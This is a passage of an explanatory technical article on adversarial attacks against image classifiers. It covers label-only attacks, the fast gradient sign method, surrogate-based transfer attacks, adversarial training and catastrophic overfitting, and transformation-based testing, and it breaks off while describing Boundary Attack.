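# Label-Only Attacks on Image Classifiers, the Fast Gradient Sign Method, and Testing with Image Transformations

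## Classifiers, adversarial examples and what a tester can see

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "stop sign". A hard-label attack, also called a decision-based or label-only attack, makes the classifier err using only the labels it returns. The attacker alters a picture slightly, submits it, reads the label and repeats the process until the label is wrong but the picture still looks the same to a person. The fast gradient sign method alters the picture in one step but requires access to the classifier's internals. Software testers test for the same weakness using ordinary changes, such as a small rotation or a blur, that should not change the label.

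A computer represents a picture as a list of numbers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, has 150,528 numbers, scaled here to run from 0 to 1. A classifier is a function f from such lists to labels. A neural network computes a score for each class, and the label is the class with the highest score. In the notation of *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (Cheng, Le and colleagues, 2018), f(x) = argmaxᵢ Z(x)ᵢ, where Z(x)ᵢ is the score of class i for picture x. A last step often turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Someone who sees only the label "cat" can't tell whether its probability was 0.98, or 0.41 with "fox" at 0.40.

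The loss is a single number that measures how badly the scores fit the true label. It is near zero when the network gives the right class almost all the probability, and it grows as that share shrinks. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the network's weights. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image describes how the loss changes when the weights stay fixed and the image changes. It is a list of 150,528 numbers, one per pixel value, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. If the entry for some value is 3, then raising that value by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.03. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train neural networks, computes the whole list in one backward pass, so anyone who can run it can tell which way to change every pixel value to raise the loss.

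Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the name "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They found that they could change a network's answer with alterations almost too small to see. Whether an alteration causes errors depends much more on its direction than on its size. On handwritten digits, they raised one small network's error rate to 100% with alterations averaging 0.058 per pixel. Random noise of 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 produced an error rate of 5%.

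*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual definition, in which an altered picture x′ is an adversarial example for the original x if the classifier labels x′ wrongly and the distance D(x, x′) is at most ε, the perturbation budget. The two most common choices of D are the ℓ∞ distance, which is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ2 distance, which is the Euclidean length of the whole change, √Σ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)². A budget has to be stated with its distance because the two distances can rank the same changes in opposite orders. Shifting every value in the photograph above by 8/255, which is eight brightness levels in an ordinary image file, gives an ℓ∞ distance of 0.031 and an ℓ2 distance of about 12. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives 1 for both. Neither distance tracks what people see, since rotating a picture by a few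 degrees changes many pixel values but hardly matters to a person. Carlini and colleagues concede that such limits match real threats poorly, but defend them as precise enough for careful work.

An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, whereas a targeted attack must produce one chosen wrong label, which is harder. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified images that the attack turns into errors within its budgets. If a classifier gets 780 of 1,000 photographs right and an attack fools it on 390 of those, the success rate is 50%, but the error rate on the attacked set is 61%, because it includes the 220 photographs the classifier already had wrong. Papers differ in which figure they report, so a reader has to check. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, avoided the ambiguity by using only 100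 photographs that all five of their networks classified correctly.

### Four levels of access

An attacker's options depend mostly on how much of the classifier they can see. At one extreme, the attacker has the network itself, including its weights, and can compute any gradient. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) had this access to GoogLeNet, an image network from Google, when they fooled it with the fast gradient sign method in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*.

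An attacker with less access sees the model's scores but not its weights. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, give the example of a Clarifai service that returned the probability that an image was unsafe for work. An attacker can estimate a gradient by changing the image slightly and measuring how the probability changes. Each change requires a query, which means submitting one image and receiving the answer. A million queries to Clarifai cost about $2,400 at the time.

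An attacker with hard-label access can't see the scores either. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a review of 164 attacks, gives the example of a face-recognition program that returns only "match" or "no match". In the current form of the task, as described in *GuidedRay* (2026), the attacker sees only the top label and must reach a preset wrong label with a perturbation no larger than ε and at most Q queries.

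Researchers disagree about how common this situation is in practice. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, justify their work on the grounds that deployed systems rarely reveal scores. Suya and colleagues think that most commercial services return scores for at least the few likeliest classes. If they are right, realism is a weaker reason to study label-only attacks than Brendel and colleagues suggest. But these attacks are also useful to a tester who owns the classifier, because labels remain usable when gradients are missing or unhelpful. Decision-tree models have no gradient to compute, and some networks have gradients that don't guide an attacker to errors even when errors lie close by, which is called gradient masking.

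Finally, the attacker may be unable to query the classifier before the one attempt that counts. They must then attack a surrogate model, a network of their own, and hope that the same picture also fools the hidden classifier. Liu and colleagues did this to Clarifai's image-labelling service, knowing neither its model nor its training data, and without querying it to build their surrogates. This often works for untargeted attacks. Targeted examples made on a single surrogate almost never produced the chosen label on another model, and Liu and colleagues had to attack several networks at once to make a large share of them transfer. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) puts the share of adversarial examples that transfer between a few per cent and almost 100%, depending on the models and the data.

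Some attacks use a surrogate but need label access to train it. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), the attackers trained their surrogate on labels they had queried from a remote classifier, which then mislabelled 84.24% of their adversarial images.

### Why a label tells so little

Ilyas and colleagues measured how many more queries an attack needs when it has only the top label instead of all the scores. They ran targeted attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 against one classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their attack needed a median of 11,550 queries with all the scores and 2.7 million with only the top label, and its success rate fell from 99.2% to 90%. Later attacks need far fewer queries than this one from 2018, but Suya and colleagues still found a gap. Within 10,000 queries, the best hard-label attack succeeded 20% of the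 time, while attacks with full scores nearly always succeeded.

Suppose a classifier gives a picture a 0.9000 probability of "cat", and brightening one pixel lowers that to 0.8997. A tester who sees scores learns how much brightening that pixel helps, but one who sees only labels gets "cat" both times. Nearly every other small change also leaves the label the same, so a gradient estimated from labels comes out as zero in every entry. Cheng and colleagues describe the loss in this setting as a step function, flat except for sudden jumps.

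The jumps lie on the decision boundary, where the predicted label switches from one class to another. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) defines it as the points where the top two classes have equal scores. For a picture on the boundary, a tiny nudge decides the label. If the boundary is nearly flat at that scale, about half of all random nudges fall on each side. Which half depends on how the boundary tilts, so each label gives information about the tilt. A little further from the boundary, tiny nudges all give the same label again, so an attacker who sees only labels has to find the boundary before learning much.

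Getting there is cheap, provided the attacker has a second picture that the classifier labels as something else, however different it looks. Random pixel noise will often do for an untargeted attack, and any picture of the target class will do for a targeted one. Call the original x and the second picture z, and blend them:

x(α) = (1 − α)x + αz

At α = 0 this is the original and at α = 1 it is z. The attacker queries the midpoint, α = 0.5. If the label is still the original one, it must switch somewhere between 0.5 and 1. If it has changed, it must have switched between 0 and 0.5. The attacker then repeats the step on the half that contains the switch. After n queries the interval is 1/2ⁿ of its first length. Ten queries narrow it to 1/1,024, whereas checking the line in steps that small could take a thousand. Going much further is rarely worthwhile for ordinary image files, because even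 for a pixel that is black in one picture and white in the other, a thousandth of the interval is about a quarter of one brightness level. At the end the attacker keeps the picture at whichever end of the remaining interval has the wrong label.

This procedure is binary search, and it measures the boundary distance, g(d), which is how far one must move from the original in a direction d before the label changes. Unlike the label, g(d) is a number that usually changes a little when d changes a little.

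Binary search finds a point on the line where the label changes, but not necessarily the one nearest the original. Suppose the label is wrong for α between 0.2 and 0.3, right again up to 0.7, and wrong from there on. The first query, at 0.5, returns the right label, so the search discards everything below 0.5 and ends at 0.7, with a much larger change than necessary. Liu and colleagues encountered this problem and searched in small fixed steps instead. For their starting direction, Cheng and colleagues combine the two methods, stepping outward from the original until the label changes and then using binary search within the last step. This can still miss a wrong-label stretch shorter than a step.

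### Transformation tests

Attackers usually start from photographs whose true labels they know, but testers want many new test cases, and someone has to work out the correct output for each. *Object-based Metamorphic Testing through Image Structuring* (2020) calls this effort the human oracle cost, where an oracle is any source of the correct output. Sometimes no practical oracle exists. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) gives the example of a program that searches medical images for lesions, where checking that it found them all may be infeasible.

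Metamorphic testing avoids this problem by checking outputs against each other. The idea goes back to a 1998 report, now online as *Metamorphic Testing* (2020), on building new test cases from old ones that appeared to pass. A metamorphic relation is an expected link between the outputs for two related inputs. The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) illustrates it with sin(x) = sin(π − x). A tester who doesn't know the sine of 1.2 can still run the program on 1.2 and π − 1.2. If the answers differ by more than rounding error, the program has a fault.

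For a classifier, the relation is that the label should stay the same after a harmless change T, so that f(T(x)) = f(x). *Sensitive Region-based Metamorphic Testing Framework using Explainable AI* (2023) lists rotation, scaling, shear and translation among the usual changes, and testers can also combine several, as TestifAI does. A transformation test checks that the predicted label stays correct after such a change. It needs no new human label, because a cat turned by five degrees is still a cat, so a thousand labelled photographs and twenty angles make 20,000 test cases. The test has to start from photographs that the classifier gets right, because a classifier that labels the cat "fox" both before and after the turn also satisfies the relation.

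Xu, Towey and colleagues (2021) write in *Using Metamorphic Relations to Verify and Enhance Artcode Classification* that a violated relation means the software must contain a fault. This is true for the sine function, because the relation is a theorem. For images it is true only if the transformation preserves the true label, and a handwritten 6 rotated by 180 degrees is a 9. So someone has to limit the transformation's severity, meaning its strength setting. Attacks rely on a similar assumption, that no change within ε alters what the image shows. One could read an adversarial example as a violated metamorphic relation, with "any change within ε" in place of "any rotation up to five degrees".

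An attacker deliberately searches for a violation, while a tester who draws settings at random learns about typical behaviour and misses rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion trials, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of showing a failure.

### What a baseline is for

A success rate alone is weak evidence of an attack's strength. A weak classifier or a large ε can make a poor attack look strong, and so can the choice of pictures. Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) found in *BlackboxBench* that pictures far from the decision boundary take more queries to attack. A baseline is a simple method that the experimenter runs with the same classifier, pictures, budgets and access as a new method, to show how much of the new method's result comes from what it adds. Szegedy and colleagues used random noise as a baseline.

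Suya and colleagues show how unequal conditions can distort a comparison between attacks. An earlier paper had introduced ODS-RGF, an attack that uses the target model's scores and four surrogate models, and compared it with Square Attack, which uses no surrogates. ODS-RGF needed fewer queries, averaging 1,242 against 2,317. Suya and colleagues then gave Square Attack the same surrogates in a very simple way. They first tried images that fooled the surrogates on the target model, and ran Square Attack only where those images failed. The average fell to 117 queries, with a success rate of 100%, compared with 97.7% for ODS-RGF.

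Transformation tests need a baseline just as much. The first is the classifier's error rate on the untouched photographs, which takes no extra work to obtain. If a classifier mislabels 22% of a set of pictures when they are upright and 30% when they are rotated, rotation has raised its error rate by only 8 percentage points.

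## The fast gradient sign method

The fast gradient sign method is the usual low-computation baseline for attacks on image classifiers. It computes one gradient per picture and takes one step, and its only setting is the budget ε. Goodfellow and colleagues derived it from their argument that adversarial examples exist because neural networks behave almost like linear functions near the pictures they classify, and a linear function of thousands of pixel values is easy to disturb.

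### Derivation

Let L(x) be the loss for a picture x with its true label. The attacker adds a change η that should raise the loss as far as possible, with no entry of η larger than ε in size. Finding the best η for a neural network is hard, because the effect of changing one pixel value depends on all the others. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore replaced the loss with its linear approximation at x:

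L(x + η) ≈ L(x) + Σ ∇ᵢL·ηᵢ

Here ∇ᵢL is the gradient's entry for pixel value i. Only the sum depends on η, and each pixel value adds its own term to it. Where ∇ᵢL is positive, the term is largest at ηᵢ = ε, and where it is negative, at ηᵢ = −ε. Either way the term equals ε|∇ᵢL|. So the best change is ε·sign(∇L), where sign turns each entry into +1, −1 or 0, and the attacked picture is

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇L)

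The predicted rise in the loss is ε·Σ|∇ᵢL|, or ε times the ℓ1 norm of the gradient (the sum of the absolute values of its entries). The method sets any pixel value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1.

The step uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so a pixel value with an entry of 0.001 moves as far as one with an entry of 3. This doesn't weaken the attack under an ℓ∞ budget, which limits each value separately. An ℓ2 budget limits the combined size of all the changes, and the best change is then proportional to the gradient itself, ε·∇L/‖∇L‖₂. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists this form as the "Fast Gradient L₂" method.

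The derivation is exact for some classifiers, such as logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the pixel values, w·x + b, and picks one of two classes by its sign. If no pixel values are clipped, the signed step changes that sum by exactly ε‖w‖₁, the most that any change of at most ε per pixel can achieve. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on unmodified digits and 99% after a step of ε = 0.25.

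### A linear example

A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 pixel values. Suppose a linear score gives each value a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, and ε is 8/255, or about 0.0314. The signed step then changes each term of the score by 0.01 × 0.0314 = 0.000314. Each pixel value moves in the direction that helps the attacker, so the changes add up to 3,072 × 0.000314, or about 0.96.

If each pixel value instead changes by the same amount but with a random sign, about half the terms go up and half go down, and they mostly cancel. The sum of n independent changes of size a with random signs has a standard deviation of a√n, which here is 0.000314 × √3072, or about 0.017. The signed step changes the score by √3072 (about 55) times that much, even though both altered pictures are equally far from the original, with an ℓ∞ distance of 0.031 and an ℓ2 distance of 1.74. In a million random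 sign patterns, the score would probably never move by even 0.09.

In general, the signed step moves the score by εmn, where n is the number of pixel values and m is the average size of a weight. This effect grows with n, while that of random signs grows only with √n, so the gap is wider for larger pictures. For the 224 by 224 pixel photograph in the previous section, the gap is a factor of 388. This plausibly explains why Szegedy and colleagues found random noise so much less harmful than their adversarial changes.

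### The results of 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues ran most of their experiments on MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, and some on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes. Confidence here means the probability that the classifier assigned to its wrong answer.

| Classifier | Pictures | ε | Error rate after the attack | Average confidence when wrong |
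|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (softmax) classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Radial basis function network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

Maxout networks consist of linear pieces. A radial basis function network is far less linear, because it gives a class a high probability only close to a stored centre. It still made many errors, but with almost no confidence, as the linear explanation predicts. Averaging twelve maxout networks hardly helped, since an attack on the whole group produced an error rate of 91.1%.

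These figures are of historical interest and don't compare well with later ones. A budget of 0.25 is about eight times the 8/255 that later work uses on CIFAR-10. Goodfellow and colleagues justified it for MNIST by noting that the digits are nearly black and white, so people can still read them. Their CIFAR-10 budget of 0.1 applied to rescaled pixel values with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so it isn't directly comparable with budgets on the 0-to-1 scale. The GoogLeNet demonstration used a smaller step of 0.007, which matches the smallest brightness difference that an 8-bit image file can store.

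Because the method takes little computation, it also made a defence practical. In adversarial training, the trainer attacks the network's training pictures and teaches it the right labels for the results. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on the untouched picture and the loss on the attacked one, and recomputed the attack for the current weights throughout training. The error rate of a maxout network on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size did almost nothing, leaving error rates of 86.2% for noise of exactly ±ε and 90.4% for uniform noise. Adversarial training also helped on untouched digits, where the error rate fell from 0.94% to an average of 0.782% once they also enlarged the network. But they measured the 17.9% with the same one-step attack they had used in training, and later work showed that a low error rate on such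 a test can be poor evidence of robustness to other attacks.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes the linear explanation. Many networks divide the space of pictures into regions and compute a different linear function in each. The paper counted the regions along the line from a picture to its attacked version, found more than in random directions, and concluded that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation. That seems a fair criticism of the idea that the picture and its attacked version lie in the same linear region. The finding is also a reason to distrust the predicted gain of ε‖∇L‖₁, but the step can still raise the loss, because the slope of the loss can change many times along the line and stay positive.

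### Targeted, random-start and iterated forms

In a targeted attack with chosen label t, the attacker computes the loss as if t were the true label and steps downhill instead of uphill:

x′ = x − ε·sign(∇L(x, t))

A lower loss for t means a higher probability for t. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) used a version in which t is the class with the lowest score. They counted any wrong label as a success, so the target only supplied a direction. On ImageNet there is a good argument for counting only the target label as a success. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out that many of its classes, such as German shepherd and Doberman, are so similar that confusing them may not be a meaningful error.

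The random-start form used by Tramèr and colleagues first raises or lowers each pixel value by α at random, where α is smaller than ε. It then computes the gradient at the changed picture and takes a signed step of ε − α. The total change stays within ε, and the attack still needs only one gradient.

Iterated attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each. With δ for the change so far, each step is

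δ ← clip(δ + α·sign(∇L(x + δ)), −ε, ε)

The clipping keeps every pixel value within ε of its original. With steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255, a value already 7/255 above its original would rise to 9/255 above it, and clipping brings it back to 8/255. The basic iterative method starts from δ = 0. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, usually starts from a random point within the budget, and careful evaluators run it from several such points and count the attack as successful if any run succeeds. PGD-10 means PGD with ten steps. Fifty steps from each of ten starting points require 500 gradients per picture, compared with one for the fast gradient sign method. On a linear score the extra steps and starting points would gain nothing, because the gradient is the same everywhere, so iteration helps only to the extent that the loss is curved.

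### Curvature and gradient masking

Suppose that moving every pixel value by t in the signed direction changes the loss by 3t − 100t². The slope at the start is 3, so the linear approximation predicts an increase of 0.094 for a step of 8/255. But the loss peaks at t = 0.015 and then falls, and after the full step it is slightly lower than at the start. A step half as long would have raised the loss by 0.022, so the full step was too long, even though the gradient was correct at the original picture.

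Real networks are quite nonlinear. On 1,000 test pictures, Tramèr and colleagues compared the loss after one step with the highest loss an iterated attack could find. For Inception v3, an ordinary ImageNet network, the ratio averaged only 19%. One step still often fools such a network, because an error doesn't require the highest possible loss.

The ratio fell to 7% on a copy of Inception v3 adversarially trained with one-step attacks. This copy's gradients pointed in less useful directions, but they were on average larger than those of the ordinary network (0.17 against 0.10), so training had not simply flattened the loss around each picture. The table gives error rates on ImageNet for ε = 16/256. The attacks aim at the least likely class, and any wrong label counts as an error.

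| Network | Untouched pictures | One step | Random start, then one step | Two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 22.0% | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 22.0% | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 19.6% | 50.7% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| Inception ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 19.8% | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

The one-step attack has little effect on an adversarially trained Inception v3, raising its error rate only 4.6 percentage points above the rate on unmodified images. Making a small random change to the image before the step raises the error rate to 64.8%. This is higher than the error rate after two gradient steps, so for this network, a random direction was a better first step than the gradient at the original image.

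This is an example of gradient masking, which Tramèr and colleagues explain can result from one-step training. The training loss is low if no picture within the budget fools the network, as the trainer wants. It is equally low if the loss bends so sharply near each training picture that the single step lands somewhere harmless, so the training objective does not favour real robustness. Pictures made with the trained network's gradients were also less harmful to other networks, and the researchers took this as evidence that training had weakened the attack itself as well as teaching the network to resist it. These pictures produced an error rate of 31.1% on the undefended Inception v4, compared with 39.2% for pictures made with the ordinary Inception v3.

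Their remedy, ensemble adversarial training, takes some of the training attacks from other networks with fixed weights, so the network being trained can't weaken those attacks. For Inception ResNet v2, the highest error rate across a set of attacks generated using other networks fell from 34.5% with ordinary one-step training to 27.0%. Iterated and random-start attacks that used the network's own gradients still worked about as well as before.

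Some defences mask gradients by design. For example, a defence might round every pixel value to the nearest tenth before passing the picture to the network. A tiny change to a pixel value almost never alters the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and the fast gradient sign method returns the original picture. Athalye and colleagues got around such defences by running the classifier with the rounding in place but computing the gradient as if the rounding did nothing. Against defences that change each picture at random, which makes any single gradient mostly noise, they averaged gradients over many random draws. They examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, all presented as able to withstand attackers with full access. Seven relied on masked gradients. The new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly, and cut accuracy to 0% in four cases.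 Adversarial training with PGD was one of the two defences that didn't rely on masking, and it kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031.

A comparison with an attack that needs no gradients can expose masking, which a later section uses as a diagnosis.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Adversarial training with PGD is slow because each update of the weights first requires several gradients for the attack. A one-step attack requires only one, so training takes about twice as long as ordinary training. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, revisited one-step training and found that whether it worked at all depended on small details. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and attacked them with 50 steps of PGD from ten random starting points.

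| Attack used in training | Accuracy, untouched | Accuracy under PGD | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the picture itself | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| One step of 8/255 from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| Seven steps of PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

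The networks that scored 0.00% were more robust earlier in training, but then their accuracy under PGD collapsed. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. Stopping training at the right moment partly prevented this for the first network in the table, which then scored 38.86% under PGD. The collapse is easy to miss because the network still resists the one-step attack used in training. According to *SORA* (2026), accuracy against that attack rises rapidly at the same time.

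Researchers have disagreed about why a random start helps. Wong and colleagues suggest that training pictures need to cover the whole budget. A plain signed step changes nearly every pixel value by exactly ε, so the network never trains on smaller changes. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues instead that a random start shortens the step, which makes the linear approximation more accurate. If a pixel value starts at a random point between −ε and ε, moves up by ε, and is then clipped, it ends at the limit half the time and somewhere between 0 and ε otherwise. The average squared change is 2/3 of ε², so the whole change is about 18% shorter than a plain signed step. With a step of 2ε, every value ends at the limit wherever it began. This is the row with a step of 16/255, where training collapsed again, and both explanations fit it. If the shorter step is why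 a random start helps, training should also do worse at larger budgets, where the linear approximation is less accurate. At a budget of 16/255, random-start training did fall well behind PGD training, with 22.24% against 30.65%.

*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) gives a third account, in which the random start matters because it lets training recover after a collapse. Its experiment trained a network without a random start but switched to PGD for a few batches (small groups of training pictures) whenever the network collapsed. This network stayed robust despite several collapses, while one trained with a random start but without the switches to PGD collapsed after about 15,000 batches.

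Later work has looked for early signs of the collapse. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, before it happens, the attack lowers the loss on a few training pictures instead of raising it. This is the overshoot in the curvature example above. Penalising such pictures during training is supposed to prevent the collapse and improve robustness further. The improvement in robustness looks doubtful given the results in *FastAT Benchmark*, where Pan and Yao (2026) compared more than twenty training methods using the same networks, settings and data. On CIFAR-10, a method with this penalty reached 47.38% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, while N-FGSM, which just starts from larger random noise, reached 47.77%.

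The same benchmark suggests that well-designed one-step training is now nearly as effective as PGD training. The two best one-step methods on CIFAR-10, NuAT and LIET, scored 50.10% and 49.99%, compared with 50.49% for the best PGD version, and took about 40% of its training time. Plain one-step training scored 37.28%, but Pan and Yao keep the weights that did best against PGD-10 on held-out pictures, so that figure doesn't show the effect of a collapse. The results can also be unreliable. NuAT fell to 14.41% on CIFAR-100, a similar set with a hundred classes, where LIET scored 26.64%. Another method averaged 32.46% on CIFAR-10 with a standard deviation of 25 points over three runs.

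Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 with the plain one-step attack and saved its weights every 100 batches. Between one save and the next, accuracy under PGD-10 collapsed from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unmodified images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the directions of the training attack and PGD fell from 0.82 to 0.00. A weak iterated attack would have missed the collapse. Under PGD with three steps of 2/255, which can change a pixel value by at most 6/255, the network's accuracy after the collapse was 86%.

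Pan's explanation concerns the weights. He also kept a running average of them, which changes slowly and stayed 44–46% robust through the collapse. He then moved step by step from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. The training loss never varied by more than 7.5%, but robustness fell by 69–77%. If the loss hardly changes along that path, it does almost nothing to steer the weights back. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) instead compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden trigger pattern that controls a network's answer. Both explanations could be right, since Pan's describes where the weights go and the backdoor comparison describes what the network has learned when they get there.

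Pan's fix resets the weights to their average whenever accuracy under PGD-10 on held-out images drops more than 8 points below its best. He applied it to a one-step method with extra loss terms. Two of four runs collapsed without the reset. None of the four runs with it collapsed, and they averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack. However, Pan calculates that seeing no collapses in four runs is consistent with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The reset did not work for plain one-step training, because the average eventually drifts there too. It also still needs an iterated attack, PGD-10, to detect the drop in accuracy.

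### Reaching a hidden classifier through a surrogate

An attacker who can't compute the hidden classifier's gradients can use a surrogate's. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, the attackers had only a small set of pictures and the labels that the target returned. They built their surrogate as follows:

1. They collected about a hundred pictures of the right general kind, such as handwritten digits.
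2. They submitted each picture to the target and recorded its label.
3. They trained a network of their own on these pictures and labels.
4. From each picture x they made a new one, x + λ·sign(J), where J is the gradient of the surrogate's output for the label that the target had given x.
5. They added the new pictures to the set and went back to step 2.

After six rounds, the attackers applied the fast gradient sign method to the surrogate and submitted the altered pictures to the target. Step 4 uses the same sign operation as the attack, but to choose useful queries. It moves pictures in directions where the surrogate's output changes quickly, because the target's labels for those pictures help most in copying its decision boundary. When the attackers used pictures of random noise as queries instead, the surrogate didn't learn.

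Their main target was a digit classifier hosted by the company MetaMind, with an accuracy of 94.97%. The surrogate's accuracy was only 81.20%, but the target mislabelled 84.24% of the digits attacked using it. A second surrogate started from 100 digits that the attackers had drawn on a laptop trackpad. Its accuracy was only 67.00%, but the target still mislabelled 78.72% of its attacked digits. So an attacker needs neither the target's training data nor a good classifier. Surrogates trained using only 800 queries made digit classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google mislabel 96.19% and 88.94% of attacked digits, respectively.

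Each round doubles the set of pictures, so starting from n pictures, ρ rounds take n·2^ρ queries, or 6,400 for 100 pictures and six rounds. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), a follow-up, describes a way to slow this growth. After the first σ rounds, the attacker extends only κ randomly chosen pictures per round, for a total of n·2^σ + κ(ρ − σ) queries. With n = 100, σ = 3 and κ = 400, ten rounds take 3,600 queries instead of 102,400. Once the surrogate exists, the attacker can make any number of adversarial pictures without further queries, while attacks that follow the target's decision boundary directly need new queries for each picture.

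Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that an attack on one network can work on another because classifiers trained for the same task end up with similar weights, so the same signed step causes errors in all of them. They tested this by giving adversarial digits made on a maxout network to two other classifiers. When the maxout network and a linear classifier both misclassified a digit, they gave it the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. For the maxout network and a radial basis function network, which is less linear, the figure was 54.3%. These results support the explanation but leave many shared errors unexplained.

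Transfer has limits. The digit attacks used ε = 0.3, nearly ten times 8/255, and attacks can transfer much less often when ε is smaller. In one set of experiments against a classifier the attackers trained themselves, 85.22% of attacked digits transferred at ε = 0.5 but only 22.35% at ε = 0.25. On ImageNet at 16/256, Tramèr and colleagues found that Inception v3's error rate rose from 22.0% to 43.8% with pictures made on Inception v4, and to 69.6% with pictures made using its own gradients. A stronger attack on the surrogate doesn't necessarily transfer better. Iterated attacks cause more errors on the network they are made for but transfer less well at the same ε, and the fast gradient sign method transferred best in Tramèr and colleagues' tests. Liu and colleagues found that a single surrogate is close to useless for targeted attacks.

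Adversarial training of the target can also block transfer if it is strong enough. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, a digit classifier trained with one-step attacks at ε = 0.15 mislabelled 10.12% of pictures when attacked at ε = 0.3 using its own gradients, and 38.54% when attacked using a surrogate's. An attacker who knows less should not do better, so the classifier's own gradients must have been misleading. After training at ε = 0.3, the rates were 0.91% and 1.31%. These low rates suggest robustness but don't establish it, because both tests used a single signed step, and the collapsed networks described above would probably also have passed the test with the classifier's own gradients.

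Some later attacks do without a surrogate and search for good signs using only the target's labels.

### What the baseline can and cannot establish

The fast gradient sign method is a fair baseline for other gradient attacks under the same ℓ∞ bound. An attack that computes fifty gradients per image should beat one that computes a single gradient, and the margin shows the benefit of the other 49. The method is an even better baseline for transfer attacks, where iteration often doesn't help.

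Comparing the fast gradient sign method with a label-only attack is less straightforward. The fast gradient sign method uses the classifier's gradient, which the label-only attack lacks, but uses it only once, while the label-only attack may make thousands of queries. If the label-only attack finds more errors, that may be due more to the classifier's gradients than to the quality of the attack.

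The fast gradient sign method always changes an image by the full amount allowed, whereas many label-only attacks look for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. To compare their results on the same scale, a tester can treat sign(∇L) as a direction d and measure the boundary distance g(d) along it. Once the direction is known, this measurement requires only labels.

A successful attack proves that an error exists within the budget ε. For a linear classifier with two classes, a failed attack proves that no change within ε works, because the signed step is the worst case. For a neural network, a failed attack proves almost nothing, because the allowed changes to a picture with 3,072 values form a box with 2³⁰⁷² corners, and the attack has tried only one of them. Even PGD tries only a tiny part of the box.

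A guarantee requires a proof that covers every change of at most ε per pixel. Wong and colleagues obtained such proofs for small digit classifiers by solving an exact optimisation problem. At ε = 0.1, a network trained with random-start one-step attacks had an accuracy of 97.53% under PGD, and they could prove that 96.8% of the digits were safe. The problem was too large to solve in a reasonable time at ε = 0.3, or for any network trained on images larger than MNIST digits.

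## Following the decision boundary with Boundary Attack and HopSkipJumpAttack

Boundary Attack, which Brendel and colleagues published in 2017, needs only labels and no surrogate. Mahmood and Rathbun (2021), in *Back in Black*, call it the first prominent attack of this kind. Unlike the fast gradient sign method, Boundary Attack starts from a picture that already has a wrong label, which can look nothing like the original, and moves it towards the original while keeping the label wrong. HopSkipJumpAttack, from 2019, also moves from a wrongly labelled picture towards the original, but uses queries much more efficiently.

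### How Boundary Attack moves

Brendel and colleagues start an untargeted attack from random noise, which they redraw if the classifier happens to return the original label, and a targeted attack from any picture of the target class. The attack then repeats these steps:

1. Draw a random change, with one normally distributed number per pixel value, and scale its length to a small fraction of the current distance from the original.
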